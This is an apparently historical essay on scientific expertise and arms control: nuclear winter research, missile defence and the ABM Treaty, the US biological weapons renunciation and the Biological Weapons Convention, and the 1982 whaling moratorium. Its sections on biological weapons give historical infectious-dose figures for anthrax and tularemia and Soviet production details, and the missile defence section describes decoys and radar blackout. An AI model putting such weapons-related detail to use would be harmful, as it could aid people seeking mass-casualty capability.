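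At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev would agree to a deal on missiles in Europe only if the United States limited its missile defence, and the summit failed over this. His scientific advisers argued that the Soviet Union could overcome such a defence cheaply, which made it safer to drop the condition. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, credits the two leaders, the Western Europeans who protested against the missiles and the American nuclear freeze movement, and does not mention nuclear winter.

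The treaty's contents do not suggest that negotiators had Sagan's threshold of 2,000 warheads in mind. They chose which missiles to eliminate by range, which mattered for warning time and the defence of Europe, rather than by how many cities the missiles might burn. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles when they had some 60,000 warheads. Although some missiles carried several warheads, the cut was far too small to bring the arsenals near the threshold.

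Later agreements went further but still left the two arsenals together above the upper end of Sagan's range. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads, and New START, which expired in February 2026, left each with about 1,700 deployed. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a study of the START talks, American negotiators used them to reshape the nuclear balance in their country's favour, whereas a government trying to get below a climatic threshold would have cared about both sides' combined total.

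### Research after the Cold War

Interest revived when scientists applied newer climate models to smaller wars. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who was in the audience at Sagan's 1983 conference, studied an imagined war between India and Pakistan with colleagues. In 2007 they calculated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities, 1.5 megatons in all, could put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by about 1.25°C. The total yield is less than a sixtieth of that in the smallest war in the 1983 table. The cooling is also much smaller, but it would last for years because sunlight would heat the soot and lift it above the level where rain could remove it.

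Scientists now disagree about how much soot would rise above the rain. In 2018, researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated in detail the fires from a nuclear war in South Asia. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, so the climate changed little. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated area had too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city. The 1983 estimate was also weakest in its assumptions about fuel.

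Estimates of famine start from a given amount of soot, so this uncertainty affects them too. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and others used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The higher figure assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, and both assume that international food trade stops. If the Los Alamos scientists are right about the fires, far fewer people would starve after a regional war. Either way, most of the deaths would occur in countries that had not fought.

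In 2025 the National Academies published a report on the environmental effects of nuclear war, which Congress had requested. The committee examined each step from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to climate and food, and found large uncertainties at nearly every one. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly had voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to assess the effects of nuclear war, with France, Russia and Britain voting against. The panel is due to report in 2027.

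## Calculations about missile defence and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Research on nuclear winter raised the damage that governments expected from a war, but the superpowers kept their weapons. Calculations about missile defence affected a different term in the joining condition, C, the cost of restraint. In the 1960s American physicists argued that an attacker could defeat a defence against nuclear missiles for less money than the defence cost. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences in both countries. Physicists reached similar conclusions about later American plans, but the United States left the treaty in 2002.

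### How an attacker defeats a missile defence

A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about twenty minutes and fall back through the atmosphere in about a minute. In the American design of the late 1960s, ground radars tracked the warheads and guided two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan, with a range of about 400 miles, would intercept warheads in space. Sprint, smaller and very fast, would attack any that got through.

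In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, explained in *Scientific American* how to defeat a missile defence system. *Stopping Sentinel*, a history sympathetic to the scientists who opposed missile defence, calls the article probably the most influential document in persuading their colleagues to join them.

The cheapest method was to use decoys. Nothing in space slows a light object down, so a metal-coated balloon keeps pace with a warhead. A later diagram in *Scientific American* shows a missile releasing empty balloons, balloons with decoys or warheads inside, and clouds of fine wire, called chaff, that reflect radar. The atmosphere slows the light objects on the way down, but by then Sprint has only seconds to reach the warhead.

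An attacker could also blind the radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The explosion strips electrons from the air, and the charged air can absorb or bend radar waves for minutes. The defender's own interceptors could cause the same blackout. An attacker with enough missiles could also send more warheads than the defender had interceptors.

The economic argument compares the cost of adding one missile with the cost of stopping it. Suppose a missile costs $10 million, a decoy $0.1 million, and an interceptor $3 million, including its share of the cost of the radars. These figures are invented for illustration. The defender fires two interceptors at each object.

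| What the attacker adds | Attacker's cost ($ million) | Defender's cost ($ million) | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile without decoys | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| One missile with one decoy | 10.1 | 12 | 1.2 |
| One missile with nine decoys | 10.9 | 60 | 5.5 |
| One missile without decoys, aimed at any of 25 cities | 10 | 150 | 15 |

The defender wins the first exchange but loses it if the attacker adds a single decoy that radar can't recognise. Decoys don't work against Sprint (last row), but it protects only the area around its base. The attacker can choose which city to attack after the defender has built the bases, so the defender needs two more Sprints at each of the 25 bases.

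These results depend on what the defender wants to protect. A defence that stops half the warheads aimed at a city probably doesn't save the city, while one that stops half of those aimed at missile silos preserves many missiles for a counterattack. In 1969 Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that Sprints could usefully guard silos, according to Time's *The ABM*. He objected mainly to defending cities and to Spartan.

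### The president's science advisers

On 4 January 1967 President Johnson met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the four scientists who had been science advisers to Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. According to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), the chiefs wanted the Nike-X missile defence system to protect 25 cities. Its estimated cost was $13 billion, but McNamara expected that to reach $40 billion within ten years.

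All four advisers opposed it, as did Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research. Donald Hornig, the adviser then in office, said three panels had reviewed the question and concluded that an effective defence was not feasible. McNamara agreed, partly because he had found that 90 to 95 per cent of American bombers would get through Soviet defences, even though the Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much as the United States on defence.

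A state doesn't need a treaty to give up a weapon that won't work, but the advisers argued that even a poor missile defence does harm. Jerome Wiesner said that each side would build too many missiles to make up for the other's defences, so more people would die in a war. Each government therefore had reason to want a treaty that restrained the other, because it would prevent the extra missiles that the other side would otherwise aim at it.

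Johnson summed up by saying that the scientists said no, but that a limited system might help in negotiations with Moscow. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited system called Sentinel, mainly to protect the country against China. *Stopping Sentinel* attributes the decision to Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him of weakness in the 1968 election. The advisers did not stop the system, but they may have helped keep it small.

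### Persuading the Soviet Union

The head of the American arms control agency had suggested a ban on missile defences to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as early as January 1964, over lunch, according to *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), from PIR Center, a Russian research institute. The Soviet Union had already begun building a missile defence system around Moscow.

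Soviet leaders thought that defensive weapons were morally better than offensive ones. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin asked his British hosts in early 1967 whether a country that relied on offence or one that relied on defence was more conducive to peace. That June he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara argued over lunch for limits on both. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem, and said that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension.

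Dobrynin later explained to an American diplomat why the meeting had gone badly. He said McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone, according to the diplomat's letter of August 1967, which the National Security Archive also holds. Dobrynin added that opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The diplomat took him to mean the Soviet military.

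Soviet scientists could dispute those arguments, and they had been hearing the American case for years. They met American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, and in a smaller group that the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, American scientists proposed a treaty on missile defence in these conversations in 1964. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

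Both men attended a meeting in Moscow in December 1967, six months after Glassboro. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records the meeting in detail. The Soviet side put on the agenda "ways of reducing" missile defences and keeping them "thin". The Americans explained that they were fitting several warheads to each missile partly because of the defences around Moscow. One Soviet participant disagreed. Another was pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offence and defence together, which he said was very different from what he had heard in 1964. The American delegation included Henry Kissinger, who later helped negotiate the treaty as President Nixon's national security adviser.

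### Bombs in the suburbs and a tied vote

The physicists had less success with Congress until the army chose its sites. Eight of the first ten were near large cities, although the Spartan missile's range made this unnecessary. In November 1968 physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago told local newspapers that the army planned to put nuclear warheads in the suburbs. They spoke at village meetings and handed out maps of the area that an accidental explosion would destroy. In Reading, Massachusetts, more than 2,000 people came to an army briefing. Most of the scientists thought the arms race was far more dangerous than an accident, but the crowds came because of the risk of an accident.

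In March 1969 Nixon moved the sites away from cities, renamed the system Safeguard and made protecting missile silos its main purpose. This removed the residents' complaint and some of the physicists' objections. The administration also told senators that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip for talks with the Soviet Union. The Senate split evenly over the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of them.

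Congress became harder to persuade after that. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected four sites intended to defend against China, which had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. The full Senate narrowly approved two additional sites at missile silos, after the White House showed wavering members a telegram in which its chief negotiator called expansion essential to the talks. In 1971 the committee rejected a site to defend Washington.

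### What the treaty allowed

The 1972 treaty allowed each country up to 200 interceptors at two sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to 100 interceptors at one site. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors over its interior. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

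An accompanying agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States finished its only missile defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months.

### Whose idea was it?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits the treaty to an epistemic community of American experts. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), he argues that leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models because nobody had experienced nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. The American government based its negotiating position on the experts' ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, gives much of the credit for that spread to Pugwash and Doty's group, which he says radically changed Moscow's position on missile defence.

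The records of 1967 support the first part of Adler's account, because McNamara made much the same argument at Glassboro that the advisers had made to Johnson. They also show ideas moving from the Soviets to the Americans, who came closer to the Soviet diplomats' long-standing proposal to reduce offence and defence together.

Cost had less influence than it seems. It explains why a government might cancel its own system, but the Soviet Union had spent heavily on defences that McNamara considered nearly useless. Local opposition explains more on the American side. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because he had concluded, after three and a half years, that Congress would never authorise the full system. The administration was therefore giving up something it could not have built, which lowered C more than the physics did. Physicists had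 contributed to the opposition, mostly by alarming people about accidents rather than by explaining decoys. Protests in suburban Illinois do not explain why the Soviet Union agreed, however.

The bargain over offensive weapons is the best rival explanation for the Soviet decision. Safeguard was useful as a bargaining chip only if Soviet leaders feared it, because leaders who were certain it would fail would have conceded little to stop it. But Doty's group argued that each side assessed the other's plans cautiously and reacted even to a doubtful defence, so Soviet leaders could have accepted the Americans' reasoning and still feared American technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements serve several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. The experts probably gave the two governments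 their reason for limiting defences at all, while Congress and the bargain over offensive weapons did more to determine when they agreed and on what terms.

### Reagan's programme

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Puzzled Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel (2013), who chaired the federation at the time, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that it replied that it had not changed its view.

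Soviet experts had reached similar conclusions. According to Garwin, a Soviet review in about 1980 rejected orbiting interceptors as too costly and vulnerable. In 1984 a group under the physicist Roald Sagdeev and the historian Andrei Kokoshin advised Moscow to build cheap countermeasures instead of copying the American programme. Over the next few years Gorbachev closed most of the equivalent Soviet projects.

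The American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, studied the lasers and particle beams proposed for Reagan's programme. In 1987 it concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether such weapons could work. Von Hippel credits technical criticism with making Congress more sceptical. Congress confined the programme to research and rejected the administration's attempt to reinterpret the treaty to allow more testing.

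The same criticism also made the treaty seem less necessary, because a government that is sure its rival's defence will fail has little reason to make concessions to ban it. After the Reykjavik summit failed over missile defence, the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that Reagan's programme would never matter militarily, so Gorbachev could stop making arms cuts depend on limits to it. Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* reports that the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later.

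The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar in the middle of Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. It let American visitors inspect the radar in 1987 and in 1988 offered to dismantle it.

### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s the United States was planning a defence against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea. In 2000 fifty American Nobel laureates urged President Clinton not to deploy a national missile defence. *Wrong Plan* argued that decoys would mislead the interceptors, much as Bethe and Garwin had argued in 1968, and proposed hitting missiles while their engines were still burning. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

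The argument about decoys still applied, but a handful of missiles was much less likely to saturate the defence. The cost argument was weaker because the American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, though spending 5.5 dollars for each of the attacker's would be ruinous against an equally rich opponent. The Soviet Union no longer existed, so the build-up that the treaty was meant to prevent seemed unlikely. The army put its interceptors in Alaska and California, far from most suburbs.

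At first, the arms race that the scientists had warned of did not seem to happen. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that the United States and Russia quickly agreed in 2002 to cut their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each. But in 2018 President Putin unveiled new weapons designed to evade missile defences and called them a response to the US withdrawal from the treaty.

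In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, with interceptors in orbit. A few weeks later the American Physical Society published a report on the much easier task of stopping a small North Korean attack. It found that most of the main problems remained unsolved, and estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. Trump nevertheless announced a design that May, at an estimated cost of $175 billion. With the ABM Treaty no longer in force, physicists could still question whether the system would work, but opponents could no longer argue that testing or deploying it would break an agreement with Moscow.

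## Expert judgements and the 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons

Biologists and chemists influenced policy on biological weapons faster than physicists did on missile defence, which they argued about for years before two governments limited it by treaty. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking any other country to do the same. Most of his advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to American security. A worldwide ban followed in 1972, which the Soviet Union signed while secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme.

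### What the trials had shown

The American biological weapons programme began in 1942 and had its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, began advising the government on these weapons in 1963. *Bioterror* (Meselson, 2002) describes the army's plans in the 1950s for anthrax attacks on Soviet cities. To estimate how many bombs the army would need, researchers secretly released harmless particles 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg.

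They also needed to know how many anthrax spores would infect a person, which was harder to establish. The dose that infected half the monkeys ranged from 2,500 to 45,000 spores in different experiments, and nobody knew whether people would respond as monkeys did. The air force eventually abandoned anthrax in favour of tularemia, partly because of this uncertainty and partly because anthrax spores might contaminate the ground for years. Prompt antibiotic treatment reliably cures tularemia, so researchers could infect volunteers, and they found that about 25 bacteria gave an even chance of infection. In 1968 the programme held a major series of trials at sea in the South Pacific, with animals as targets.

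Meselson writes that American and British research had shown that germ weapons could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas, though with many uncertainties in use. This contradicts the common story that the United States gave them up because they did not work. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the US programme had "finally reached fruition" when Nixon ended it.

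### The 1969 review

The review began for political reasons. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for it on 30 April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of chemical and biological programmes. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered it four weeks later.

That October the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, summarised the findings. The table combines the staff's description of lethal agents with details from Meselson.

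| | Biological agents | Chemical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time before victims fall ill | One to several days | Seconds, for some nerve gases |
| Amount needed | A small amount can infect hundreds of square miles | Large quantities |
| Likely use | Against whole populations | On the battlefield |
| Protection | A mask | A mask and a protective suit |
| American stock in 1969 | About half a ton, dried | About 30,000 tons |
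| Nixon's decision | Destroy | Keep for retaliation |

The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They would be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and acted too slowly for timely retaliation. The staff thought germs that only made people ill might help, but only against a poorly equipped enemy that could not hit back. They listed four options, from a full arsenal to research for defence only, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the last.

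By the time Nixon met the full National Security Council on 18 November, the policy on germ weapons seems to have been nearly settled. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official records, describes a meeting mainly about chemical weapons.

### A cheap weapon for weak states

Scientists had reached the same conclusion before the staff did. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, reminded Kissinger in October that the president's science committee had already recommended ending all offensive biological work and destroying the stocks. In July, 29 scientists, lawyers and other specialists had discussed the subject at a meeting in Massachusetts, which one of Kissinger's staff attended. Slater, who ran the Salk Institute for biological research, wrote to Kissinger that the group thought germ weapons added nothing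 to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable (Slater 1969).

Meselson had made a similar case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the day Laird asked for his review. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson called germs "ridiculous weapons" for one nuclear power to use against another. He said they would not damage any missiles, and the victim would have days to fire back. He also said that nobody knew whether an anthrax bomb would work, though his later account of the trials was less doubtful. He told the senators that germs did have advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons.

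Meselson traces that last point to a 1963 visit to Fort Detrick, when an officer told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls concluding that the United States should want weapons of mass killing to stay too expensive for most countries. American research was showing other countries how to make a cheap one. If he was right, the cost of restraint, C in the joining condition, was negative, because the United States would be safer without the weapon even if no other country gave it up. That would explain why it acted without waiting for a treaty.

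Meselson calls this argument unbeatable, but it is hard to show that it decided the matter. The council's staff noted that germ weapons were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them. But when they compared the options, they weighed only the political costs against the doubtful military value. The records are better evidence that officials saw little use for the weapons than that they feared showing others how to build them.

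### Sheep, tear gas and a wish for credit

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the army's Dugway proving ground in Utah, apparently because of a test of the nerve gas VX. American troops in Vietnam were also using large amounts of tear gas. Many governments thought this broke the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had not ratified.

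These complaints were mostly about chemical weapons, though, and Nixon did not give those up. He promised not to use lethal or incapacitating gases first and sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but the army kept its nerve gas for retaliation and went on using tear gas in Vietnam. If protest had been the main reason for his decision, he would probably have given up more of the chemical weapons. The advisers' judgement of military value better explains why he treated the two kinds of weapon differently.

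But Nixon wanted credit for disarmament, and a president with that motive would also have chosen the weapon his advisers valued least. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this. Kissinger told Meselson by telephone that the government had worked quietly, which made it hard for opponents to organise. Politics probably explains why the review happened in 1969 and why Nixon announced the result so publicly, while the expert judgements explain which weapon he gave up.

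The announcement did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. The Joint Chiefs wanted to count them as chemical weapons and keep them. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons, and in February Nixon banned them all. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one passage had mattered to the president, which concerned his credibility and quoted a newspaper's question about how he could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. This recollection is late and second-hand, and in the same interview Meselson wrongly credits the ABM Treaty to Reagan. But it is believable, because the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the army's toxins was worth further research.

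### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in the summer of 1969. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger passed on Nixon's order to support it. The Soviet Union first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

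Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not have weapons designed to deliver them. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China can each veto an investigation.

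The United States could accept such a weak treaty because it had already given up the weapons, so joining required almost no further concessions. Inspection would also have been difficult. Tanks that grow anthrax can also grow useful microbes, and the Indiana plant built by the United States in 1944 to make anthrax bombs later produced animal feed and veterinary antibiotics for Pfizer. Inspectors would have learned little by counting bombs, because the United States kept small stocks and relied on a factory in Arkansas that could quickly make more.

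### The Soviet programme

The American argument about military value should have applied in Moscow too, since the Soviet Union had its own nuclear arsenal. But a government that intends to cheat can sign a treaty without giving up its weapons. The argument about setting an example was also weaker there, because other countries cannot easily copy a programme they don't know about. Soviet leaders also received different expert advice. In the early 1970s the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged them to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons, which brought money to his field.

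Meselson describes a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, built in the early 1980s, with ten 20,000-litre tanks for growing anthrax and machines for putting the spores into bombs. It made test batches but never a stockpile, because it was meant to start production if Moscow ordered it. Its first director, Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, has written that he believed the American renunciation was a hoax. He also claimed that the military had ordered a stockpile of twenty tons of smallpox. In its official declaration in 1992, however, Russia admitted to large factories but denied any stockpiles.

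Wampler suggests that American conduct encouraged such suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, against Nixon's order. The Soviet programme was already expanding by then, so the revelation may have helped to justify the expansion but could not have started it.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation Meselson found plausible for several years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. The treaty had provided no way to check this while the Soviet programme was running.

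### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance, after which people vomited, bled and died. Haig said a sample of leaves and stems contained trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi. The next year his department reported more than 6,000 deaths in Laos alone. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Geneva Protocol.

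Other scientists examined the yellow spots under microscopes and found mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to help carry the poison into the lungs. But the pollen came from plants in the region, the mixture varied from spot to spot, and most of the grains were empty, as they are after a bee has digested them. In 1984 Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, went to Thailand and found that large wild honeybees leave their nests in swarms to defecate, often flying too high for people below to notice. One of these showers fell on the researchers. Chinese scientists had already traced similar yellow showers in Jiangsu province to bees in the 1970s.

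The evidence for poison also weakened. The early positive results came mainly from one university laboratory. US Army chemists and British and other government laboratories could not confirm them in the samples they tested. Meselson had helped bring about the treaty, so he had a reason to doubt a charge that might destroy it, but other scientists could check the pollen themselves.

Bee droppings do not explain why the refugees fell ill or died. Laotian and Vietnamese forces certainly attacked the Hmong. In 2007 the researchers Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer concluded from declassified records that the evidence strongly supported the use of some lethal agent. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. But the claim about fungal toxins depended on the samples and is very probably wrong. It is still uncertain whether the Hmong suffered some other chemical attack.

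In 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention, citing a secret weapons programme and the alleged use of toxins known as "yellow rain". He was right about the programme and probably wrong about the toxins. Outsiders could not reliably tell which charge was true, so the weakness of one gave them a reason to doubt the other. Americans who believed both had reason to think the treaty was worthless. A false accusation can therefore lower governments' estimates of r as much as a true one. Partly in response to the yellow rain allegations, the United Nations General Assembly gave the Secretary-General authority in the 1980s to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks, but not secret production.

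### The failed protocol and the talks since

After the Cold War, the convention's members tried to add a protocol on inspection. Government experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that none was enough alone, but some could be useful in combination. Negotiations began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed visits and quick investigations when another state raised suspicions.

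In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. According to Wampler, the Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared that inspections would expose US defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Meselson blames the drug industry's lobbyists, who he says never consulted their own members. The head of the drug company Merck told him over lunch that it would welcome visits to its factories, though not to its research laboratories, because the price of a drug has little to do with the cost of making it. This was one executive's opinion, given after the talks had collapsed.

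The administration's doubt about verification was more serious, because a factory's equipment may not show what the factory is for. But supporters of inspection did not need it to catch every violation, as long as it made cheating riskier. Some senators had rejected the nuclear test ban two years earlier because they, too, wanted near-certain detection.

Russia used the convention's complaint procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of supporting weapons research in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. Later that year the convention's members set up a working group to discuss verification again, among other subjects. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but had not agreed on an inspection system by then. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce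 the convention with a verification system based on AI, but he did not explain how it would work. The next review conference is due by 2027.

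## Uncertain whale counts and the 1982 whaling moratorium

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which governments set the rules for whaling, voted to end commercial hunting. Its scientists could not agree how many whales there were, and many supporters of the ban gave that uncertainty as their reason. By the early 1990s the scientists had better counts and a tested method for setting safe catches, but the IWC kept the ban. Norway, Iceland and Japan now hunt whales commercially without its approval.

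### The blue whale unit

Whaling countries set up the Commission under a 1946 convention. Each year it set a limit for the Antarctic, the main hunting ground, in blue whale units. According to Statistics Norway, one unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. A limit of 10,000 units allowed from 10,000 blue whales to 60,000 sei whales. The unit was based on how much oil each species yielded and gave scarce species no protection. Crews hunting fin whales could get as much oil from chasing one blue whale as from chasing two fin whales, so they kept killing blue whales even after the species had become too scarce to justify a voyage of its own.

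In 1960 the Commission asked three scientists from outside the Antarctic whaling countries to work out how many whales could safely be caught. John Gulland, a British fisheries scientist who later joined them, wrote that in thirty years the catch of blue whales had fallen from nearly 30,000 in a season to barely a hundred. The whaling countries rejected the cuts his group recommended. In 1964 the Commission could not agree on any limit, so Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Netherlands settled on 8,000 units among themselves. NZPA-Reuter's *Antarctic Whaling* (1965) reported a limit of 4,500 for the following season, down from 15,000 three years earlier, but by then few blue whales remained.

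The scientists' warnings were clear enough, but other fleets could catch any whale that one fleet spared. A government could also exempt itself from a new rule by filing an objection within 90 days.

### Sustainable yield

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, by 53 votes to none with three abstentions. Ten days later the United States proposed the same halt to the Commission, which then had 14 members, and lost by six votes to four. According to Gambell (1992), in *Whither Whaling?*, the Commission thought it more practical to regulate each species and stock (a group of whales of one species living in a particular area). It abandoned the blue whale unit and in 1974 adopted the New Management Procedure as a compromise.

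The procedure relied on the idea of sustainable yield. In an unhunted stock, births roughly balance deaths. Hunting leaves more food for each survivor, so births exceed deaths and whalers can take the surplus every year without shrinking the stock. The surplus is largest at some middle size, which the scientists generally took to be 60 per cent of the original number. Under rules still in the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule*, whalers may take up to 90 per cent of that largest surplus from a stock at or above this size. The limit drops steeply for smaller stocks and reaches zero at 54 per cent of the original number.

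Suppose scientists believe that a whale stock once had 10,000 whales and now has 6,000, and that at this size it would grow by 4 per cent a year without hunting. The surplus is 0.04 × 6,000 = 240 whales, and the catch limit is 0.9 × 240 = 216. The table shows what happens if whalers take 216 when the estimates are wrong.

| What is true | Whales now | Growth rate | Yearly surplus | Correct limit | Change after a catch of 216 |
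|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 6,000 | 4% | 240 | 216 | +24 |
| There were always half as many whales | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 108 | −96 |
| The stock grows half as fast | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 108 | −96 |
| Both estimates are twice too high | 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 54 | −156 |

In the last case the stock would be gone within 17 years if its growth rate stayed at 2 per cent. In the third, it would shrink by only 1.6 per cent in the first year, and the decline would take many years to detect with counts that could be wrong by 20 per cent either way. The rule was also sensitive to the number of whales before hunting began. If the invented stock once had 12,000 whales, its most productive size is 7,200. The 6,000 survivors are 17 per cent below that, so the correct limit is zero.

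### Data from the whalers

Errors of this size were common. Much of what is known about them comes from a staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), written by American supporters of the ban. It records that most of the Commission's scientists had found several errors in Peru's data on Bryde's whales and concluded that earlier estimates were two to six times too high and that only about 1,000 whales remained. Undersized whales, which were illegal to catch, had filled half of Peru's quota that year.

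Scientists often judged a stock by how many whales a boat caught per day of hunting. This figure can hide a decline, because whalers go where whales are still plentiful and their boats and methods improve. Japan had not released the data behind one of its sperm whale estimates, so nobody else could check it.

South Korea's records looked worse. When fin whales in its waters became a protected stock in 1976, its reported catch of fin whales fell from 13 to zero, while that of Bryde's whales rose from zero to 43. According to a campaigners' article reprinted by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, these supposed Bryde's whales yielded about 15 tonnes of meat each. A Bryde's whale normally yields 6.5 tonnes, and Korean fin whales had yielded between 15 and 20.

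The staff report attributed much of the uncertainty to poor or incomplete data from whaling states. Those states had little reason to resolve doubts about a stock as long as the doubts did not stop the hunt.

### The vote of July 1982

Supporters of a ban needed three-quarters of the votes cast. According to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*, a 1980 proposal to protect sperm whales failed with 14 votes in favour and six against. It would have passed if one opponent had changed sides. But 18 countries joined the Commission between 1980 and 1982, and most of them opposed whaling.

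In July 1982, at Brighton, the Seychelles proposed setting every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The Commission would keep the rule under review and make a comprehensive assessment of the stocks by 1990, after which it could consider other limits. The motion passed by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Without the new members' votes, it would almost certainly have fallen short of the 21 needed to overcome seven votes against.

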